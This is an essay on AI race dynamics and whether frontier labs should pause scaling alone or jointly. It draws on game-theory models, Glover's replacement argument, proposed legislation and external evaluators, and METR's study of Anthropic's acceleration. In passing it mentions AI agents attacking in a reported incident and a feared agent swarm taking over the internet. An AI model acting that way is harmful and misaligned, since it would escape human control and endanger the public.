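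He may be right about that, because real labs are not equally strong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, including Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute) models two states that choose between racing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing. Both pause if they think losing control would do enough harm, and both race if they think it would do little harm and they are nearly level. But under some conditions the leader pauses because it is likely to win and fears a catastrophe, while the weaker state races because it sees a small chance of overtaking the leader. If labs behave the same way, the leader can't stop the weaker lab from racing by giving assurances about its own conduct. The weaker lab has to become more afraid of a catastrophe, or some outside authority has to restrain it.

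It is even harder for states to assure each other that they will slow down. In his September essay, Amodei hoped for eventual coordination with China, but he also asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's commerce ministry rejected the plan. The export controls may be sensible, but a government that reads both proposals in the same essay has little reason to believe the other side would slow down once it was safely ahead.

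The labs' own estimates of the risk therefore weaken the excuse that they are trapped. A lab can reasonably race until the law changes if it thinks the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but if it thinks the game is a stag hunt, it can do much more on its own, such as letting rivals verify its promises and saying publicly under what conditions it would slow down.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

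The best-known philosophical treatment of this excuse is Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", which the journal Etyka published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover thinks most of us would not take this excuse seriously from a hired killer, but that it is hard to refute if we judge actions by their consequences, as he does.

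Glover separates it from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they have qualms, until they notice that each lunch is 100 beans and that nobody would miss a single bean. So this time, in the wording that Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) reproduces, "each takes one bean from each plate". The villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when small harms add up, each person is responsible for a share of the total, even if nobody can notice that share. If five labs together bring a dangerous capability forward by a year, none of them can excuse itself by saying that it contributed only a few weeks.

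This doesn't refute the scientist's argument, though. The beans the bandits take add up, but if someone equally able would take the scientist's place, there will be just as many weapons either way. Glover also doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, because a fair description of the scientist's choice has to mention that a replacement is waiting. If everyone acted as the scientist does only when a replacement was waiting, the result would again be no worse.

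Glover replies by looking for effects that the excuse leaves out. The scientist who refuses to work on chemical weapons can do something useful instead, and can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. A refusal on principle may also make the work less respectable among colleagues, whereas a rejected applicant would only complain about the job market. Some of these effects feed on themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, when people start selling a currency, confidence falls and more people sell. It is often impossible to predict where a spiral will start, so someone who cares about consequences has to allow for the chance of one.

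He admits that these effects won't always be enough, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. But he adds that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could make a great difference. A frontier lab is much more like Russell, because its rivals, investors and governments all watch what it does. The race may well be a spiral, with each lab buying chips because the others are. A lab that slowed down might also start a spiral in the other direction.

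Glover also gives the labs some support. He doubts what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. He thinks people who follow it whatever the consequences may keep their own hands clean while others suffer for it. If Anthropic's models were safer than the ones that would replace them, and did not speed up AI development, he would probably say that it should build them. But the people who judge whether those conditions hold are usually the ones who want to do the work. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the essay, warns that people would "rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior" if they generally accepted this kind of reasoning.

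Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, told Semafor in 2023 that he had wanted "to displace money that doesn't care" and that this plan had failed (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). He still rejects the suggestion that AI would have come much more slowly without him, since well-known founders have no trouble raising funds. But he has conceded that the criticism is fair if his investment is judged as a policy rather than a single act. Other worried donors reason as he does, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. On that view, Tallinn should consider what happens if everyone who thinks like him invests, even though his own investment changes very little.

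Thinking in policies can change the right answer even in the prisoner's dilemma above. Suppose Lab A and Lab B reason similarly enough that B makes the same choice as A with probability m. Pacing is then worth 1 + 2m to A on average, and racing is worth 4 − 2m, so A should pace if m is above three quarters. Glover's objection to asking "what if everyone did the same?" is weaker here, because the lab is predicting what others will do from the fact that they think alike, rather than imagining that they will copy it.

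Wei Dai, a computer scientist who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubts that people's decisions are linked closely enough for this to work. He stayed out because he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans or acquire a financial reason to think well of it. Tallinn says it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused to invest. He is probably right about his money, because other investors would have supplied it, but a lab that trains the strongest model in the world is much harder to replace.

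## Slowing together or stopping alone

Most people inside the labs who want a slowdown want every lab to slow down at once, and think their own lab may keep scaling until then. This is consistent, just as a shopkeeper can support a law closing all shops on Sundays while opening on Sundays until it passes. How far this excuses their lab's scaling depends on how likely a joint slowdown is, and on whether one lab could make it more likely by slowing down first.

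### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and senior people at Google. They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society might therefore need "the option to buy time", they wrote, but every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means.

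They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who wanted an immediate slowdown could sign alongside people who only wanted one to be possible. That probably helped attract so many names, but it also means the number of signatures doesn't show how many lab employees would accept a slower schedule for their own next model.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a good reason for signing anyway. He thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. If the labs are in a stag hunt, each will hold back only when it is fairly sure the others will too, so it helps if everyone can see that rival companies' chief scientists share the worry. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

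### Three steps and five principles

Amodei borrowed the letter's title for his September essay, in which he proposed three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
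2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators are there partly to make the second step possible. Labs can't inspect each other's work, so they need someone else to confirm that a promised slowdown is happening.

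The leaders of Anthropic's three best-known competitors responded favourably to the call. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk did so within days, and Axios reported in December that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed it too. Their support committed them to very little, because most of the plan depended on laws and agreements that did not exist. Musk's largest cluster, Colossus 2, grew by about a third between August and the end of November. He may sincerely want a common slowdown, but his endorsement is not evidence that one has begun.

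In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. His five principles would require labs to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a lab that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

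Legal waits of the proposed length could matter. Over the six further generations of Claude that Häggström imagined, they would add up to between 360 and 540 days, compared with 84 for Anthropic's voluntary waits. That is roughly the lower half of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. The real delay would again be shorter, because work with older models could continue. A lab might also avoid some waits by making several small improvements, none of which counted as a much stronger model. Lawmakers would have to choose a measure that labs couldn't easily game, and OpenAI's published pretraining loss is one candidate.

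Amodei still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". So he accepts that a lab should stop alone under some conditions, but those conditions depend on what Anthropic believes about safety, not on what its competitors do.

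The Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, led from Berkeley by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, challenges his position on feasibility. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg 2026) describes the group's proposal. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models, and governments would gradually replace most or all of the existing ones with chips that can only run approved models. The new chips would be of little use for training even if stolen. The group concludes that a pause of at least a decade is feasible if world leaders would prefer one, provided they could trust each other to pause too or detect cheating in reasonable time.

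That is a large condition, and Amodei could reply that the leaders' unwillingness is what makes a pause infeasible. But the report weakens the common argument that a pause must fail because it would be technically impossible to enforce. Its proposal would also let people keep using existing models, so they would keep some of the benefits of AI while development stopped.

### Why 2026 and not 2023

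Amodei judges a slowdown by asking "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks alignment researchers could not have used it well in 2023 because the models were too weak, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong with it. He also cites the faster progress since the summer of 2026 and the agents' attacks in the Hugging Face incident as reasons for urgency that did not exist in 2023.

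This argument is stronger than it may look to someone who signed the 2023 letter. If a pause that year had delayed every later model by six months, the models of December 2026 would arrive in June 2027, but the first really dangerous models would also arrive six months later, so researchers would have no more time between the two. A slowdown now would lengthen that interval. If alignment researchers learn mainly from models like today's, a month of delay would help them more now than it would have in 2023. They may also get more done in that month, since AI can do some of the research, provided the labs assign it to safety.

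A six-month delay in 2023 would still have helped lawmakers and others whose work depends less on the latest model. The July letter is awkward for Amodei because he and its other signatories complained that the world still lacks the tools to pace AI. Engineers and diplomats could have started developing those tools in 2023, even if using them then would have been a waste.

His reasoning also needs a stopping point, because researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's, and a lab could always use the same argument to put off slowing down. Amodei avoids this by saying when the danger might come. In September he feared that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. But he also thinks that even the safety laws now under way lag at least a year behind the technology. If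 both estimates are right, the legislation he proposed in November is likely to come after the danger it is supposed to prevent. Only voluntary steps, which labs can take without waiting for Congress, could come in time.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf, a political scientist who has spent years studying technology executives' manifestos, believes Amodei means what he writes. But he objects that Amodei's worry "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was ahead in the race when the September essay appeared, and Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise whatever gets in its way. Gabriela Ramos raises a similar concern in *What Dario Amodei’s recent call for a pause on AI gets wrong* (2026), where she supports stronger governance of AI but warns against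 giving developers too much influence over it.

Karpf's most useful criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. But the law requires banks to admit their supervisors, who are backed by the threat of heavy fines. Evaluators who work at Anthropic by invitation have no such law or threat behind them. Karpf also sees a problem with their pay, since he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much, they will sooner or later apply for jobs there. He is reminded of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who writes that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

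Amodei asked governments in September to make other companies accept evaluators, and in November he included evaluators in his proposed law. A law could give them powers that no lab could withdraw, and could charge the labs a fee to pay them. They could still be tempted by much better-paid jobs at the labs they evaluate. Karpf's criticism therefore applies fully to the voluntary arrangement, the only one that exists, and less strongly to the one Amodei wants Congress to create.

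Axios reported in December that Trump's adviser David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit, often to keep out smaller rivals. The charge is most plausible against the first three principles. Risk assessments, audits and evaluators cost a company with large revenues relatively little, whereas a start-up that wants to train a frontier model might struggle to afford them. A speed limit, however, most restricts whoever has the strongest model, and Anthropic has at least a joint claim to that position. A company that wanted to protect its lead would be unwise to ask for such a rule, because it would give competitors two or three months to catch up.

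Two further details count against Sacks. Companies that write their own rules usually want a single national law that overrides stricter state ones, and some protection against lawsuits. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not shield a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with both points. The argument is less convincing because Anthropic had been secretly circulating a draft bill to lawmakers shortly before.

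Alexander rejects the idea that warnings about AI are a corporate scheme, partly because experts with no company to promote are equally worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to get higher priority. This is good evidence that the labs did not invent the fear. It doesn't answer Karpf, who accepts that Amodei is sincere but wants someone else to write the rules.

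### The antitrust problem

In the United States, competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce. Labs that agreed to improve their models more slowly would come close to that, and customers could complain that they were paying for worse products than competition would have produced. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

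On 18 September, within a week of the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The allegation seems weak as a description of what had happened by then, since several executives had praised an idea and the companies were all still expanding. But the lawsuit shows how exposed the labs would be to legal action if they did what Amodei proposes. It may also make their lawyers nervous about statements that would be useful in a stag hunt, such as a promise to slow down if the others do.

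Critics of big companies distrust the request for a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse" and proposes its own way to structure safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate sharing safety methods from agreeing on how fast to train. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models doesn't restrict anyone's output, so Altman is probably right that engineers can start now. An agreement on training speed is much riskier, and Amodei has good reason to want the government's protection for it. He could also get what he needs without a waiver if Congress required every lab to wait 60 to 90 days, since the labs would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement.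 The difficulty is again how long Congress would take.

A unilateral pause is the only form of slowdown that a lab could begin tomorrow with little fear of antitrust law, because it requires no agreement with anyone else.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Around the beginning of November, Scott Alexander published the essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for a position he thought was becoming too popular among people who worry about AI. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, which covers people, companies and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that alignment is a serious problem. Under SURA, such a company must stop even if it expects the race to go on without it. Its employees should resign, including those who work on alignment. Such a country should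 ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to continue.

Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause. He supports working for it but thinks it will probably fail. In that case everything depends on Plan C, in which the careful companies win enough time at the end of the race to make their AI safe. Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes this plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*. The careful companies race ahead and widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and devote all their effort to making one system safe, which they release at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. This is burning the lead again, except that several labs might do it together.

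If most of the hope lies in Plan C, SURA is a bad strategy, because it removes careful companies from the front and careful people from those companies for the sake of a global pause that will probably not happen. Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argues that safety measures such as extra monitoring and delays cost money, and that a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

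Decker also believes that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, which is hard to reconcile with his fear of a pause. If the danger is that far away, a lab that stopped for a month or two would have years to recover its position before the lead mattered.

Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that Plan A will probably fail, and he accepts that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C. But he expects, without being sure, that reasonable forms would help both plans. He thinks people who resign from a major lab and explain why succeed in raising the alarm, and that every advance in capabilities uses up time that Plan C would also need. He also notes that the two sides differ less in practice than it first appears, since both want a global pause.

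### Irving's limited pause

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander chose an easy target. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he argues that the objections fail against a pause that is limited or conditional. His version works like this:

1. A frontier lab announces that it has stopped capability research. It can stop only its frontier training runs, or stop smaller capability experiments too.
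2. The lab defines the pause in its own terms, using the teams and projects it already has. It offers to work with other companies and countries to improve the definition and make it easier for them to adopt.
3. The people who worked on capabilities move to alignment research or to the company's products. Nobody has to lose a job.
4. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the lab resumes training.

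A company that stops alone avoids much of the work that a joint agreement would require, because it only has to tell its own teams what to stop doing. In a joint agreement, five companies would have to negotiate over what counts as a frontier training run, and each would look for the definition that hurt it least.

The third and fourth steps weaken the usual argument that rivals would take over whatever the lab gave up. A lab that followed Irving's plan would keep its chips, researchers and customers. With demand for AI growing faster than supply, it could use the spare chips to serve more of those customers and perhaps earn more. It would still fall behind in training, but it wouldn't give its competitors the resources to go faster. The plan also avoids the second part of SURA, since careful employees would stay at the lab.

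A limited pause can be worth attempting even if it will probably fail. If a joint pause would be worth nine times what the lab loses by trying and failing, the attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above one in ten.

Irving also disputes Alexander's view that companies would agree to a conditional pause more easily than to an ordinary one. A company that says "we will pause if the others will" has to judge what its competitors would do in a situation that has never arisen. Irving doubts that companies act on such ambiguous evidence. They are more likely to keep waiting for certainty, and if they all wait, none of them will pause.

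His own plan still partly has this problem, because the lab has to judge whether any rivals have followed. A rival might stop one training run and continue another, or announce a pause that it had already scheduled. Mistakes would at least be less serious under his plan, because a lab that misread the evidence would resume too early, after showing its rivals that it was willing to stop, rather than never pausing at all.

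### What the two sides still dispute

Irving's version answers Alexander's claim that a lab which stops must leave the race to others. But some people do hold the view Alexander criticizes. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to stop its work on self-improvement without waiting for its competitors, and some campaigners think every developer has a moral duty to stop regardless of what the others do. Alexander's objections still apply to them, unless developers do have that duty.

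How quickly rivals would respond could decide whether a lab should stop alone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took months to follow Anthropic in publishing a scaling policy, which is much easier than stopping a training run. A chief executive can order a pause quickly, but the board, investors and customers might all object. If Anthropic leads by less than a month, as CA23 estimates, it would probably lose first place by pausing long enough to see whether rivals followed. Someone who expects to need Plan C would consider that a serious loss, though it would matter little to someone who thinks a lab can do most of its good from second place.

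There are also reasons to pause later rather than now. Danger will be easier to see when models are stronger, so rivals and governments may be more willing to follow. A pause that failed now might convince a lab's board never to try again. On the other hand, a short pause now would let labs learn how to define and verify one, and make their mistakes while the stakes are lower. Without that practice, the labs in Plan C would have to arrange their first pause at the most dangerous moment of the race.

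Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects more fundamentally that Plan C amounts to the same thing as the cruder view that America should race ahead and dominate. In both cases, people who believe they are the good side accelerate to get there first. He draws on one of Alexander's own earlier essays, which favored "asymmetric" weapons such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, over violence and rhetoric, which work for anyone. Racing works equally well for anyone with enough chips, so a policy of racing whenever you trust yourself more than your rivals would be a disaster if everyone followed it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both reasoned roughly this way.

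According to *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander replied that his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree. Pace strongly dislikes Alexander's position and describes it as support for the lesser of two evil companies in a race to extinction.

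Alexander's second choice would also run into the antitrust problem. A few leading companies would have to agree in private to stop improving their products when each might be weeks from a decisive advantage. They would also have to decide which competitors were careful enough to include. If they waited until the last moment, they might not have time to get legal permission. So even supporters of Plan C have a reason to want the law settled, and evaluators working inside every leading lab, long before anyone needs to pause.

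## How much one lab moves the frontier

The dispute over whether a lab should stop scaling alone depends on how long one lab's restraint would delay frontier progress, and so does most of the criticism of labs that keep scaling. A simple model can show which facts matter and how long the delay would be under different assumptions.

### A model of the delay

This model is illustrative. Its inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured them.

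Count all the work that advances the frontier, in chips and researchers, as 1. One lab supplies a share s of it. If the lab withdrew, its rivals would take over a fraction r of its contribution. While it competes, it also makes its rivals more effective, by frightening them into working harder or showing them what works, and this raises their effort by a fraction c. Without the lab, total effort would be

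E = (1 − s) ÷ (1 + c) + r × s

The first term is the rivals' effort without that stimulus, and the second is the part of the lab's work that they take over. Progress probably rises more slowly than effort, because labs that keep secrets repeat much of each other's work. The model assumes that it rises with the square root, so doubling the effort makes progress about 1.4 times faster. If a dangerous capability is T months away with the lab in the race, the lab's withdrawal delays it by

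delay = T × (1 ÷ √E − 1)

Suppose the lab supplies a quarter of the effort, slightly more than an equal share among the five frontier labs, and the capability is three years away.

| Assumption about the lab | r | c | E | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals replace it easily and ignore it | 0.9 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.5 months |
| Rivals replace over half of it and react a little | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.864 | 2.7 months |
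| Rivals can't replace it and react strongly | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.675 | 7.8 months |

Suleyman's view of Inflection was close to the first row, and Zarkesh's view of Anthropic is closer to the last. The longest delay is about 17 times the shortest, even though the lab is the same size in every row.

Rivals' reactions to a lab can matter even if the lab is easy to replace. If rivals took over 90 per cent of its work, but had been working 20 per cent harder because of it, its withdrawal would still delay the frontier by about three months. A lab therefore can't refute the charge of acceleration just by showing that somebody else would buy its chips. But a small lab that rivals ignore makes little difference. If it had a 2 per cent share and rivals took over 90 per cent of its work, the delay would be about a day.

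The model also gives a rough estimate for a limited pause like Irving's, in which the lab keeps its chips and staff, so r is zero. If rivals carry on exactly as before, a three-month pause delays the frontier by about 12 days (3 × (1 − √0.75) ≈ 0.4 months). Most of the benefit would have to come from rivals joining the pause, as Irving hopes, or from safety research the lab did in the meantime.

The square root is the most arbitrary part of the model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

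labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. If this held for total effort across the whole field, the three delays would be 0.9, 5.7 and 17.3 months. Those figures are probably too high, because competing labs mostly don't share results the way colleagues in one lab do. At the other extreme, if every lab did exactly the same work, losing one would cause no delay.

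This formula can also treat chips and people separately. Suppose rivals took over all of a lab's chips but replaced only half of its researchers' work. Total labour would fall to 0.875 and progress to about 93 per cent of its former speed, which would add 2.7 months to a three-year wait. This happens to match the middle row. "Someone else will buy the chips" is therefore a good argument for a high r, but not for an r of 1.

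### If only the leader counts

Adding up everyone's effort makes sense if ideas, staff and tools move freely between labs. If labs share nothing, the frontier is whatever the best lab has reached. Removing any other lab then causes no delay, and removing the leader delays a capability by at most its lead over the second lab. The delay is shorter if the second lab can speed up by using the leader's old chips. If Anthropic leads by less than a month, as CA23 claims, its withdrawal would delay the frontier by less than a month, however large its clusters are.

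The true delay could be longer than the lead, because the leading lab also affects how fast its rivals move. The second lab may be only a month behind because it copied the leader or feared it, and without the leader it might have moved more slowly for years. The lead is therefore a reasonable estimate of the delay if the leader stopped tomorrow, but it doesn't reliably show how much the leader has already accelerated the field.

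The best public measure of such leads is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. These are the main increases in Epoch AI's record score from March 2025 to March 2026, leaving out three smaller ones by OpenAI.

| Model | Lab | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 |
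| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |

If we remove OpenAI's models from the list of records and keep Google's dates the same, a score of 147 arrives in November 2025 instead of April, a delay of seven months, and a score of 150 arrives about three and a half months later than it did. If we remove Google's models instead, a score of 153 arrives only 23 days later. The OpenAI figures are upper limits, because the list omits any model from another lab that passed 147 or 150 without setting a new record.

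The index's margin of error is also too wide to distinguish a 23-day lead from a tie. The range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.3 to 155.1, which covers three months of progress at that year's pace of about 15 points a year. The dates are also public release dates, so a lab that holds a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, looks further behind than it is.

The leader-only picture gets some support from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), where the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the index up by lab. In that breakdown, progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024 because OpenAI's models, which were then setting most of the records, sped up. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, and Anthropic has since taken over the frontier in the same way. If that is right, OpenAI's success didn't speed up Anthropic's models for about a year. That suggests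 a low c in the short run, although Anthropic may have reacted at once and needed a year to get results.

A lab's contribution also depends on what we measure, since a lab could supply a large share of progress on one kind of task and very little on another. Epoch AI looked for faster progress on four measures and found it on three, around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth was an index built from a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

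A lab's share also changes over three years, although the delay model assumes it stays fixed. Revenue is a rough guide to that share because it pays for chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. A 2024 estimate of Anthropic's share would now be far too low.

### Adding a team to the race

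Critics also think an extra lab makes the others less careful. The best-known model of this is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013.

In this model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

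With n teams, the safety level in equilibrium depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses the maximum capability ÷ (n × e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses that capability ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × e).
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses its lead over the second team ÷ e.

If the maximum capability in the model is 1, enmity between teams is total and the teams have no information about capabilities, adding a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 75 to 80 per cent. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks. With full information, an extra team also increases the danger on average, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability.

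The exception is when teams know only their own capability. An extra team makes each of the others less careful, but it also raises the likely capability of the winner, and a more capable winner can take more precautions. If even the most capable possible team would take some risk, then under the formula the extra team helps on balance only when e is below 1 ÷ (n² + n + 1). For a sixth team joining five, that is about 3 per cent. The teams would have to be almost indifferent to who won, and Zarkesh's account of how Anthropic regards its rivals suggests they are not.

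In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, when teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the second team, so a strong runner-up makes the leader cut corners. This is awkward for the idea that Anthropic could do most of its good from second place. A lab in fifth place would do much less harm. Teams in the model also take more risks when they know everyone's capabilities than when they know nobody's. That counts against labs publishing their compute and training losses, unless publication helps them agree to slow down, which the model doesn't allow for.

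The model doesn't represent when AI is developed, so it can't show whether an extra lab makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. It also gives every team the same preferences, whereas Anthropic's defence is that it cares more about safety than its competitors do.

Later models qualify this conclusion. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues found that teams that ignore safety win if the prize is close, but in a long race much depends on how often carelessness causes setbacks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe showed that a team far behind may take risks with safety to catch up, so a close race isn't always the most dangerous. The weaker state behaves similarly in Roussel and colleagues' model. An extra lab is therefore more likely to increase the danger than reduce it, but the effect depends on the lab's position in the race and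 how near the finish is.

### How followers catch up

If followers can reproduce a breakthrough quickly, a lab can't protect its lead for long by keeping its methods secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched the full version of o1 in mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

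These lags help estimate how long a lead lasts. They are less useful for estimating c, because a follower may have reached the same result through its own research. If followers trained on the leader's own models, that would be stronger evidence of a knock-on effect.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude that they could use to train their own models, a practice called distillation. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

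That speed suggests MiniMax wanted the capabilities of the strongest Claude model, so Anthropic's progress was helping at least one competitor. The report counts exchanges, but nobody outside the companies knows how much worse their models would have been without them. Anthropic identified the culprits itself, and it used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already favoured.

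If Claude disappeared, the three companies could distill OpenAI's or Google's models instead. Anthropic therefore gives them only the difference between Claude and the best alternative, which is small if the leading labs are a month or two apart. Distillation also mainly brings followers closer to the frontier. That matters a great deal to someone like Suleyman, whose main worry was the spread of capable models, but it only indirectly affects when a dangerous capability first appears.

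### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a frontier lab's speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary of the assessment, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

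METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

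That result depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

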